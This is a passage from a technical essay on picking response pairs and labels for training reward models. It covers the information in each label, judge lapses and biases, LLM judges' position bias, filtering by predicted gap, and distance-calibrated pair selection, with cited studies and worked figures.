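A developer who can give a range for the unknowns can maximise the efficiency in the worst case. Biedermann and Dette (2005), in *Numerical Construction of Parameter Maximin D-Optimal Designs for Binary Response Models*, calculated the best two-point solutions. In one case, the weight lies between 1 and 2, and the bias is worth at most half a unit of the feature in either direction. The best feature difference is then 1.01, close to the 1.03 that is best for a weight of 1.5 and no bias. For the logistic curve, Biedermann and Dette recommend using the middle of the range if the range is not too large. Developers can also label in rounds and update their guess after each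 one, as many pair-selection algorithms do.

### Many features at once

A reward model has far more than one weight. Liu and colleagues list the number of features that various language models provide, which is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For a reward that is a weighted sum of such features, Shen and colleagues write the information as

I = Σ p(1 − p) · v vᵀ, where v = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B).

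The vector *v* is the feature difference for one pair. Its outer product, *v vᵀ*, is a square table of the products of every two entries of *v*. The inverse of the whole sum approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. D-optimality again means maximising the determinant, which is zero until there are at least as many pairs as weights. Shen and colleagues therefore also describe a version that adds a constant to the diagonal, which amounts to assuming in advance that very large weights are unlikely.

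Each pair contributes the product of *v vᵀ* and p(1 − p). Doubling the feature difference *v* quadruples every entry of *v vᵀ*, but it also doubles any nonzero quality gap, which shrinks p(1 − p). Once the gap is wide, p(1 − p) falls roughly as e^(−gap), so its decline soon outweighs the gain from a larger feature difference.

The conflict disappears for pairs whose differences cancel out. Suppose accuracy and clarity each add 1 logit per unit. If reply A is one unit better on both, the gap is 2 logits. If A is one unit more accurate but B is one unit clearer, the two replies tie, though their features differ just as much. Labels on this tie show the relative importance of accuracy and clarity, because judges would lean towards A if accuracy counted for more. Each label on the tie gives 0.25 units of information about the difference between the two weights and none about their sum, while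 each label on the 2-logit pair gives 0.10 units about the sum and none about the difference.

Atkinson and Woods work out the D-optimal mix for two features like these and a constant bias, when neither feature can differ by more than one unit. With both weights equal to 1, 59% of the labels go to ties of this kind and 41% to pairs 2 logits apart. With both weights equal to 2, 52% go to ties and the rest to pairs about 1.8 logits apart, even though pairs could be as far as 4 logits apart.

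The zero at the top of the table's last column applies only when a single feature separates the responses. With many features, a near tie can be among the most or least informative pairs in the pool, depending on how much the two responses' features differ. The formula also assumes the features are fixed, but developers usually train the whole language model, which changes them.

### Deciding which response is better

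Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of two responses is better, for instance to choose one to publish. The developer then doesn't need to know how large the gap is, and a wider gap always makes the better response easier to identify.

Near a tie, the agreement rate exceeds 50% by about d/4. The average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, the excess has to be 1.645 standard errors, which gives

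n ≈ 4 × 1.645² / d² ≈ 10.8 / d².

At a gap of 1 logit, this gives 11 labels, which is also the exact answer for an odd number of voters. At 0.2 logits, it gives about 270. Making the gap five times smaller multiplies the number of labels by 25.

Stopping early roughly halves these numbers. Suppose the developer collects labels until one response is *m* votes ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that response is the better one with probability σ(md). At a gap of 1 logit, 95% confidence requires a lead of 3 votes, which takes about 6 labels on average. At 0.2 logits, it requires a lead of 15 votes, which takes about 136 labels. The label count still grows as 1/d² because the required lead grows as 1/d, while the average lead gained per label is proportional to d.

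A reward model can sometimes learn to rank a near tie with fewer labels by learning from other pairs. Suppose two responses differ by 0.2 logits because of a small difference in one feature, and other pairs have a wider gap of 2.4 logits because of the same feature. The model then only has to learn whether the feature helps or hurts. The majority of three labels on the wide pairs is right about this 98% of the time, compared with 95% for 270 labels on the near tie itself. This method fails if the responses in the near tie differ in some other way, such as a subtle error that never appears in the wide pairs.

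### Why guarantees worsen with the range of rewards

Theoretical guarantees for reward learning often contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The factor comes from p(1 − p), the information one label carries about the gap between two responses, where p is the probability that one is preferred to the other. At a gap of d logits, p(1 − p) is 1/(2 + e^d + e^(−d)), so one unit of information takes 4 labels at a tie, 57 at 4 logits, 405 at 6 and about 22,000 at 10.

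Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved limits on how accurately the qualities of a set of items can be estimated. They assume a bound on the qualities, and for the Bradley-Terry model the constants in their upper limits on the error grow exponentially with that bound. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their bound is inversely proportional to the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take within the allowed range, where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given error therefore grows with the inverse square of that value, which is about 3,200 for a range of 4 logits.

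A guarantee of this kind has to hold even if every pair has the widest gap in the range. It is also looser than a bound based on Fisher information, which would give a factor of 57 at 4 logits instead of 3,200. This is because the proof combines the noisiest possible labels, which occur at ties, with the flattest part of the choice curve, which occurs at the widest gap, although no single pair has both. The bound is therefore a poor forecast of how many labels a typical dataset needs, but comparisons do provide less information at wide gaps.

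Intermediate responses can remove the exponential growth in labels. Measuring a gap of 10 logits with a standard error of 1 logit would take about 22,000 labels if a developer compared the two responses directly. With three more responses spaced evenly between them, the developer can measure four gaps of 2.5 logits and add them up, as Thurstone did for the items at the ends of his scale. That takes 57 labels per gap, or 228 in all. Measuring a range R in steps of d with the same standard error takes R² / (d² p(1 − p)) labels. The best step is again 2.40 logits, and the total grows with the square of the range.

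Some prompts may have no responses of intermediate quality, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025) address the lopsided preferences that result in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They study online training, in which the policy generates new responses while judges label them. Earlier guarantees for this setting needed a number of labels that grew exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward. Their algorithm needs a number that grows only as a power of R_max.

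Their algorithm compares the policy's responses with those of a second policy, which it periodically replaces with an improved one. It explores based on uncertainty about preference rates rather than rewards. If a response already wins almost every time, the algorithm uses no labels to determine whether it is 6 or 10 logits better. As the second policy improves, good responses face closer competition and the labels become informative again. A label at a gap of 10 logits still carries almost no information, but the method needs fewer labels because it doesn't try to measure such gaps. This is reasonable when the aim is a good policy, but it doesn't give calibrated scores across the whole range.

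### The 85% rule

A well-known result about learning seems to imply a gap similar to the D-optimal one. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) studied models that learn to sort examples into two categories by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its errors. They found that learning is fastest when the examples are hard enough that the model gets about 85% of them right.

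In one model of learning to sort examples into two categories, each example lies a distance Δ from the boundary between them, and the learner perceives it with normally distributed noise. The learner is right with probability Φ(βΔ), where β is the inverse of the noise's standard deviation and gradually rises with training. Accuracy improves with β at a rate equal to Δ times the height of the standard normal curve at βΔ. For a given β, this rate is highest when βΔ = 1, where accuracy is 84%. As the learner improves, the examples have to become harder to keep accuracy at that level.

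If the noise is logistic instead of normal, the peak is where z p(1 − p) is highest, with z = βΔ. The D-optimal gap maximizes the same quantity, so both are at 1.54 logits and 82% accuracy. They coincide only because the logistic curve's slope equals its Fisher information. With normal noise, the peak is at 84% accuracy and the D-optimal gap is at 87%.

The 85% rule from Wilson and colleagues does not support choosing pairs on which 85% of judges agree. Wilson and colleagues assume that the labels are always correct and that only the learner makes mistakes. In preference data the judges make mistakes too, and the agreement rate describes the judges, not the reward model. The reward model may already rank a pair correctly every time when 85% of judges agree on it. The rule also concerns how fast a learner immediately improves on a single skill, whereas Fisher information concerns the precision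 of the final estimate.

The same kind of calculation for gradient descent on Bradley-Terry labels gives a different answer, which changes during training. Take a single feature with a true weight of 1, and let ŵ be the model's current estimate. The average update from a pair with gap x is proportional to x(σ(x) − σ(ŵx)). At the start of training, when ŵ is zero, the update keeps growing as the gap widens. Once ŵ is close to 1, the update is proportional to x² p(1 − p) times the remaining error, where p = σ(x), and is largest at a gap of 2.40 logits, where judges agree 92% of the time.

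## Label errors at small and large gaps

The calculations of Fisher information assume that judges err only because they perceive quality with random noise, which causes fewer errors as the gap widens. Real judges also click the wrong button or stop reading, which can happen at any gap. They have different tastes, and they share biases, such as a liking for long answers, that consistently push close decisions the same way.

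The table gives the chance that a judge picks the worse response. The third column adds a 3% lapse rate, meaning that 3% of labels are wrong however wide the gap is. The last column instead assumes that the worse response is longer and that every judge values the extra length at 0.5 logits.

| True gap (logits) | Ordinary noise | Noise and 3% lapses | Noise and a length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 45% | 57% |
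| 1 | 27% | 28% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Lapses hardly matter for near ties, but they cause more than nine in ten of the errors when the gap is 6 logits. The length bias causes errors mainly at small gaps, where it can lead most judges to prefer the worse response. The table has no column for differences of taste because, where tastes differ, no single response is worse for everyone.

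### Lapses

If λ is the lapse rate, the choice curve becomes

P(better response wins) = λ + (1 − 2λ) σ(d).

With λ at 3%, agreement levels off at 97% instead of 100%. Some authors also include in the lapse rate the lapses in which an inattentive judge guesses right. *Psychophysical measurements in children* uses this definition, under which a lapse rate of 5% gives a ceiling of 97.5%.

The standard Bradley-Terry model has no λ, so it can account for a wrong label on a wide pair only by shrinking the estimated gap. The next table shows what happens when a developer fits this model to many labels collected at a single true gap.

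| True gap (logits) | Agreement with 3% lapses | Fitted gap (logits) | Fitted gap as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 0.93 | 93% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 1.80 | 90% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 3.01 | 75% |
| 6 | 96.8% | 3.40 | 57% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 3.47 | 43% |

The shrinkage also makes predictions less accurate for narrow pairs. Suppose quality depends on one feature, and a developer trains on equal numbers of pairs 4, 6 and 8 logits apart. The fitted weight is 0.58 times the true weight. For a pair 1 logit apart, the model predicts that judges will agree 64% of the time, but they actually agree 72% of the time. In reinforcement learning, compressing scores this much has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by 1.7.

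A few lapses do this much harm because the loss gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model. At a predicted gap of 6 logits, the gradient from one lapse cancels the gradient from about 400 correct labels.

*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) demonstrates the problem with a visual detection task of six blocks of 50 trials. In the block with the easiest stimulus, the observer gets the first 49 trials right. If the observer then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong, the slope of the fitted curve falls from 1.045 to 0.560. When the fit also estimates a lapse rate, the slope is 1.062.

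Wichmann and Hill then simulated observers with lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fits that ignored lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the worst cases included stimuli that observers almost always get right. More trials narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value without reducing the bias. Assuming a fixed lapse rate worked only if the assumed rate was within about one percentage point of the real one, so they recommend estimating the rate from the data within narrow limits, such as 0 to 6%.

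Lapses also lower the most informative gap for estimating a weight, from 2.40 to about 2.1 logits with a known lapse rate of 3%. At that rate, a label loses about two thirds of its information if the pair is 4 logits apart and 14% if it is 1 logit apart.

A developer can measure the lapse rate directly with catch trials, the psychologists' term for very easy items mixed in with the rest. About 300 pairs in which one response is gibberish would be enough to measure a rate of 3% with a standard error of one percentage point. The items have to be easy for the judges, not just for the developer. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that errors on the easiest items in an experiment can also come from low sensitivity. If crowd workers miss a false claim that an expert would spot at once, they have made an error because the gap is small for them, not because they lapsed.

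Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, created a much more extreme case by randomly flipping 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted preference rates moved towards 50%. The lapse formula explains both results. With λ at 30%, no pair can have an agreement rate above 70%, so the best-fitting gap never exceeds 0.85 logits. The ranking is preserved because most labels still favour the better response at every gap.

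### Biases that judges share

Collecting more labels averages out ordinary noise, but not a bias that the judges share. In the length-bias example, each judge has a 57% chance of picking the worse response from a pair 0.2 logits apart, and a majority of 101 judges would pick it 93% of the time. The bias outweighs quality whenever the worse response is longer and the true gap is below 0.5 logits.

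Position bias is easier to deal with than length bias, because the developer controls the order of the responses, and reordering them doesn't change their length. In the same near tie, judges without position bias would prefer the better response 55% of the time. If every judge adds 0.5 logits to whichever response comes first, the better response wins 67% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. Showing it first half the time brings the average to 54.7%, close to the original 55%.

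In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured position bias in 15 language models that acted as judges. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same answer both times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 was consistent for 82% of pairs, GPT-4o for 76% and Claude 3 Haiku for 57%. They also repeated some prompts unchanged at a temperature of 1, which allows random variation in the output. GPT-4o gave the same verdict almost every time, so its inconsistency came from the order of the answers rather than from random variation.

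Shi and colleagues found that judges were most consistent when one model was clearly better than the other. They measured the gap by how far a model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 50%, and consistency was lowest near 50%. Part of this relationship results from their scoring, which counted an inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side. A model with a win rate of 90% therefore cannot have had inconsistent verdicts on more than 20% of its pairs, and a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, whatever the true gap.

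But the arithmetic does not require low consistency near 50%, since a perfectly consistent judge could also split its verdicts evenly between two models. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that judges contradict themselves less often when the two answers' scores are further apart. The evidence therefore supports the expected pattern, in which judges go by position when the answers are nearly tied and by quality when the gap is wide, but the plotted curve probably makes this pattern look stronger than it is.

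*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a similar result for length. The judges correctly declared a tie between two identical answers, but when one answer was lengthened by repeating the items of its own list, they often preferred it, even though the repetition added nothing useful.

Bias can also cause label errors when the gap in quality is large. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested language models as judges of mathematics, using pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. When the correct answer came from the weaker of the two models that wrote the pair, judges often picked it less than 20% of the time. The proposed explanation is that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. Such problems may also be unusually tricky, since the stronger model failed on them. Choosing pairs that differ widely in correctness does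 not guarantee reliable labels if the judge can't check the answers.

### Differences of taste

When labels from many users are pooled, two responses can look nearly tied even though two groups of users have strong, opposite preferences. If one group is larger, the disagreement can look like ordinary label noise. Suppose 70% of users want a short answer, the rest want a detailed one, and each user favours their preferred version by 3 logits. Each user then makes the same choice 95% of the time, but only 68% of the pooled labels favour the short answer, the same share that ordinary noise would produce at a gap of 0.76 logits.

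In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such splits in two datasets that several people had labelled. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if people preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, someone strongly preferred one response and someone else strongly preferred the other.

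The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted likely causes, often several for one pair. They attributed 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2 partly to response length. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes.

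Their method cannot fully separate taste from noise. Two careless judges may also disagree about a pair that happens to differ in length, and a researcher reading it later would see the difference in length but not the carelessness. Telling them apart would require the same person to label the same pair again, as Thurstone's students did for some pairs of nationalities. The best evidence for taste comes from pairs where judges strongly prefer opposite responses, because ordinary noise around a near tie should seldom produce them.

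Reward models often predict a wide quality gap between two responses even when people strongly disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and compared the average gaps it predicted. The gap was 1.57 rating points for pairs on which people agreed, 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 for pairs that most people considered tied. A developer who keeps only pairs with a wide predicted gap would therefore keep many pairs on which people strongly disagree. Majority voting makes the problem worse because a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

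Zhang and colleagues instead trained on every individual label and had the model predict a distribution of rewards for each response. This made the model better at distinguishing pairs that labelers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. It scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Difficulty that quality does not explain

Some responses are hard to judge for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, measured this with 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 language models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the original article. For each group of judges, Cong and colleagues fitted the model

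log [P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c,

where θ is the summary's quality, ρ the strictness of the judge, δ the strictness of ratings on that criterion, and τ_c the difficulty of moving up from rating c. They then calculated the average distance between the actual ratings and the ratings that the fitted model predicted. A large distance marks a summary as hard to judge on that criterion, after allowing for its quality and for strict judges.

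People and models agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but much less about which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.15. When Cong and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the three human experts and the larger models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but only 0.09 for difficulty.

Averages from so few raters are noisy, which lowers the correlation for difficulty. The differences between criteria are more reliable because each is based on all 1,600 summaries. By each group's own median, consistency with the article was hard to judge in 75% of cases for the models and 51% for people. Coherence was hard to judge in 35% of cases for the models and 57% for people. These models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, seem to have particular trouble checking facts against a source.

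The study used ratings, so it did not measure how often judges would choose the wrong response from a pair. But its results suggest that two pairs with the same true gap can have quite different error rates. They also suggest that replacing people with language models changes which labels are unreliable as well as how many.

### Finding bad labels with a predicted gap

Some developers use a reward model's predicted gap to find suspicious labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model saw the data in a different order. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. They call this average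 the preference strength. Later filtering methods use similar measures.

Preference strength is negative when the models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one, as they did for about a quarter of the training pairs. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response was "That's a tough one", the rejected response was a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength was −5.86.

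To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the held-out pairs, then sorted the pairs by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the human labels in the group with the highest strength, 54% in the group closest to zero and 16% in the most negative group. GPT-4 is an imperfect standard, although it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time in a separate test.

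Wang and colleagues next trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out labels, but reversing the labels in those tenths made them about as useful as ordinary pairs. The next two tenths, with strengths around zero, gave about 50% accuracy. All the higher tenths were useful, but the top tenth was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which is a sign of overfitting.

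In these results, near ties and wrong labels on pairs with a large quality gap both have low preference strength, but labels on near ties are nearly random, while the wrong labels are systematically misleading. Any filter that ignores the sign of the preference strength will mistake the wrong label in the study-advice example for a very clear preference.

### Training on the widest pairs

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for wide gaps. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to predict the absolute gap for every training pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps.

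A test of whether the predicted gap reflects agreement had GPT-4 label 512 of the training pairs 12 times each, then split the pairs into fifths by predicted gap. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the narrowest gaps and for over 50% in the fifth with the widest. It agreed with fewer than half of the original labels in the narrowest fifth and with 83% in the widest.

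The rise in label agreement is large, even with about 100 pairs in each fifth. The rise in unanimity is less useful as a measure of agreement between judges. If 12 independent judges each had a 60% chance of choosing the better response, they would be unanimous about 0.2% of the time. GPT-4 was unanimous far more often than that, even on pairs with small gaps, because repeated answers from one model share biases.

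For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues kept between 40% and 100% of the pairs, starting with those with the widest gaps. As a control, they trained on random subsets of the same sizes. They used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, then used GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. The table gives the policies' win rates, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

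| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset of wide pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Training on the pairs with the widest gaps beat training on random subsets of the same size at nearly every fraction of the data, and usually beat training on the full dataset. Results generally got worse when Lin and colleagues kept less than 50 to 60% of the data, although the 3-billion-parameter model did best with 40%. They suggest that the widest pairs alone teach too simple a preference. DPO improved similarly, winning 73.6% of comparisons when trained on the widest 60% of pairs and 66.8% when trained on all of them.

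The table overstates what a developer could expect, because Lin and colleagues picked the best fraction for each model using the same test results they report. Results also vary between training runs. For Mistral, a random 60% of the data beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain. Comparing the best wide subset with the best random subset partly corrects for this, since both had the same chance to benefit from luck, and wide pairs still have an advantage of 6 to 9 points.

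### Does a wide gap make the loss less noisy?

Lin and colleagues explain their result by the noise in the training loss. If *g* is the gap that the model in training predicts and *p* is the agreement rate, the average loss over many judges would be

expected loss = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

When a pair has only one label, the loss is either −log σ(g) or −log σ(−g). Lin and colleagues calculate the mean squared difference between this loss and the expected loss. They conclude that the difference is smaller when agreement rates are high and similar across pairs, which favours wide and uniform gaps.

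Their calculation assumes that the label always goes to the better response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges pick the better response only at rate *p*. Let Y be 1 if the judge picks it and 0 otherwise. Then

single-label loss − expected loss = (p − Y) g.

This averages to zero, so using one label per pair does not bias the loss. Its variance is p(1 − p)g². If the model predicts a tie, the variance is zero, because the loss is the same whichever response the judge picks. If the predicted gap equals the true gap, the variance rises as the gap grows to 2.40 logits and then falls.

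A label is also most informative about a weight at that gap, for the same reason. Multiplying all the scores by a common factor is like changing a single weight whose feature difference is *g*, so when the predicted gap equals the true gap, the Fisher information about the scale of the scores is also p(1 − p)g². A developer who removes pairs to reduce this noise removes exactly as much information about the scale.

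The filter did not reduce the noise. For Llama-2, the 60% of pairs that Lin and colleagues kept had an average predicted gap of 1.89 logits, which implies an average of 0.37 among the pairs they discarded. If those were the true gaps, the variance of the loss would be 0.41 for a typical kept pair and 0.03 for a typical discarded one. Kept pairs would also be about 12 times as informative about the scale, which helps explain why pairs with wide gaps outperformed a random subset of the same size.

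It does not explain why they beat the full dataset. If the discarded labels had contained only ordinary noise, each would still have added a little information, and removing them should have made the reward model slightly worse. More likely, many of the labels were systematically wrong. At a true gap of 0.37 logits, 59% of labels should favour the better response, yet GPT-4 disagreed with more than half of the labels in the narrowest fifth. When Lin and colleagues trained on the narrowest pairs first, the reward models' accuracy dropped below 50%, whereas random labels would have left it at about 50%.

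Mislabelled pairs could have small predicted gaps because the scoring model was trained on those same wrong labels. Similar pairs in the data push its scores in one direction and the wrong label pushes them in the other, which leaves the predicted gap close to zero. If this happened, the experiment supports removing mislabelled pairs but is weaker evidence about correctly labelled near ties.

Lin and colleagues also report that filtering improves "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model assigns to the response labeled as preferred. For Llama-2, this measure rose as they kept fewer pairs with wider gaps, but actual accuracy stayed about the same. Calibrated accuracy rises when a model becomes more confident, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

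Suppose a model ranks 70% of test pairs correctly and always predicts a gap of the same size. It is well calibrated if that gap is 0.85 logits, which corresponds to a 70% preference rate. Its "calibrated accuracy" is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If the gap is 2 logits instead, the model is badly overconfident, but its "calibrated accuracy" rises to 65%.

In the experiment by Shen, Sharma and Qin, the two properties moved in opposite directions. Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback made the reward model less confident, and its calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

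## Differences in quality and differences in content

In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the agreement rate depends only on the quality gap, so two drafts of the same email that are 1 logit apart should be exactly as hard to judge as an email and a phone script that are 1 logit apart. Under Thurstone's full law, the two pairs can differ in difficulty because the law includes the correlation between the judge's impressions of the two responses.

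### Shared impressions

Suppose two replies to the student with the late assignment are identical except for their last few sentences. A judge who finds the shared opening too apologetic thinks less of both replies. This effect cancels out in the comparison, so only noise from the sentences that differ can change the choice. If the shared text accounts for 80% of the variance in the judge's impression of each reply, the correlation between the two impressions is 0.8.

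If two impressions each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). This is 1.41 when the impressions are uncorrelated and 0.63 when r is 0.8.

| True gap (standard deviations of one impression) | Agreement, correlation 0 | Agreement, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 79% |
| 1 | 76% | 94% |
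| 2 | 92% | 99.9% |

A correlation of 0.8 has the same effect as multiplying the quality gap by 2.2. When two replies are nearly tied, a majority vote with that correlation needs about a fifth as many labels to find the better one.

The Bradley-Terry model has no correlation term, so it estimates a wider gap in quality when agreement is higher. In the second row of the table, its estimates would be 0.57 and 1.30 logits for two pairs with the same difference in quality.

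Shared text does not make the remaining difference easier to notice. If two long replies are identical except that one gets a date wrong, judges who overlook the date will split evenly between them.

### Trade-offs between features

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed people pairs of rectangles and rewarded them for picking the larger one. Some rectangles were 5 times as tall as they were wide, and others 1.5 times. People made fewer mistakes when both rectangles had the same proportions. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) fitted a model to 3,744 of these choices. Its estimates imply that when one rectangle is 10% larger than the other, people pick the larger one 91% of the time if the proportions match and 67% if they don't.

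The model divides the quality gap by a distance:

P(A beats B) = F((q(A) − q(B)) / D(A, B)).

Here *q* is quality, F is an increasing function and D measures how much the features of the two options differ. Part of this distance comes from the quality gap, and the rest comes from differences that offset each other, as when one rectangle is taller but narrower. He and Natenzon show that the choice always gets easier as the quality gap grows and harder as the offsetting differences grow. They also had to add a fixed distance to every pair of rectangles. Without it, the formula would give the same agreement rate for any two rectangles of equal proportions, even if their areas were almost identical.

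With text, such a distance can arise because judges weigh features differently. Suppose judges give accuracy and clarity an average weight of 1 each, and the two weights vary independently between judges, each with a standard deviation of 1. If reply A is one unit more accurate than reply B and equally clear, 84% of judges prefer A. If A is three units more accurate but two units less clear, the average gap is still 1, but only 61% prefer A.

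Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure how easy a comparison is by a similar ratio. They divide the difference in value by a measure of dissimilarity, which for products is the sum of the value differences on each feature, ignoring their signs. An earlier draft, *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024), gives an example with phone plans for a customer who uses 12 GB a month:

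| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total cost | Ratio when compared with plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11 | $3.35 | $51.20 | 0.93 |
| B | $32 | $1.60 | $51.20 | 0.23 |
| C | $10.50 | $4.45 | $63.90 | – |

Plans A and B are both $12.70 cheaper than C, but A is easier to recognise as better than C because their monthly fees are almost the same. In experiments with products like these, people chose the worse option about 5% of the time when the ratio was highest and more than 30% of the time when it was lowest. Some of that difference comes from the value gap itself, which is the ratio's numerator. The later version reports that closeness in value cannot fully explain why people contradict their own earlier choices more often when trade-offs are larger.

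Ease of comparison also matters when judges see more than two responses. Adding a slightly worse copy of one option can make people choose the original more often, which economists call the attraction effect. *Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) explains such effects as sensible behavior by a poorly informed chooser when some options are easier to compare than others. Asking judges to rank several responses may therefore produce different preferences than showing them the same responses in pairs.

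### Style as a shortcut

Content differences also affect what a reward model learns from a label. When a model starts with its weights at zero, the first update to each feature's weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. If 80% of the chosen responses use bullet points and 30% of the rejected ones do, the model starts by rewarding bullet points, even if judges cared only about accuracy. Later training can correct this only if the data include enough pairs in which the better response lacks bullet points.

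This is a particular risk when the two responses come from different language models, each with its own style. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful. The distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here *r* is the gap that an outside reward model predicts, which is negative if that model scores the rejected response higher. The edit distance *e* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. *p* is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the language model gives the two responses before training.

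Like Shubatt and Yang's ratio, DCRM divides a quality gap by a distance. But edit distance counts a harmless change of wording as much as a decisive correction. It also tends to grow with length, so DCRM favours short responses.

Huang and Goyal used DPO to train several small language models on response pairs for 60,000 prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The length-adjusted win rate is against a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

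| Source of the two responses | Average edit distance | Average DCRM (× 10⁻⁵) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 14.2% |
| Both from Llama 3.2 | 434 | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma 2 | 370 | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 526 | 1.68 | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma 2, one from Mistral | 542 | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| The same pairs, with Gemma 2 always labelled better | 542 | 0.44 | 10.3% |

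Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the predicted gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone.

The last two rows contain the same responses, so the drop in win rate comes from the labels, not the distance. Gemma 2 is the stronger model overall, but its response was not always the better one. The consistent difference between the two models was in style. For example, Gemma 2 used more emojis, and the model trained on the fixed labels learned stylistic features like this.

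To build better datasets, Huang and Goyal use best-of-N² pairing, which generates N responses per prompt and keeps the pair with the highest DCRM among the N² combinations. The usual method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Compared with that method, best-of-N² pairing on Llama 3.2's own responses reduced the average predicted gap by 15% and the edit distance by 18%, and raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2, the win rate stayed at 22.4%.

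Leaving the predicted quality gap out of the formula for Llama 2 lowered the win rate to 14.8%, because the method then picked the two most similar responses. Leaving out edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but worsened results on another benchmark. The quality gap therefore accounted for most of the method's benefit, and the benefit of penalising distance was small and uneven.

### Pairs made by minimal revision

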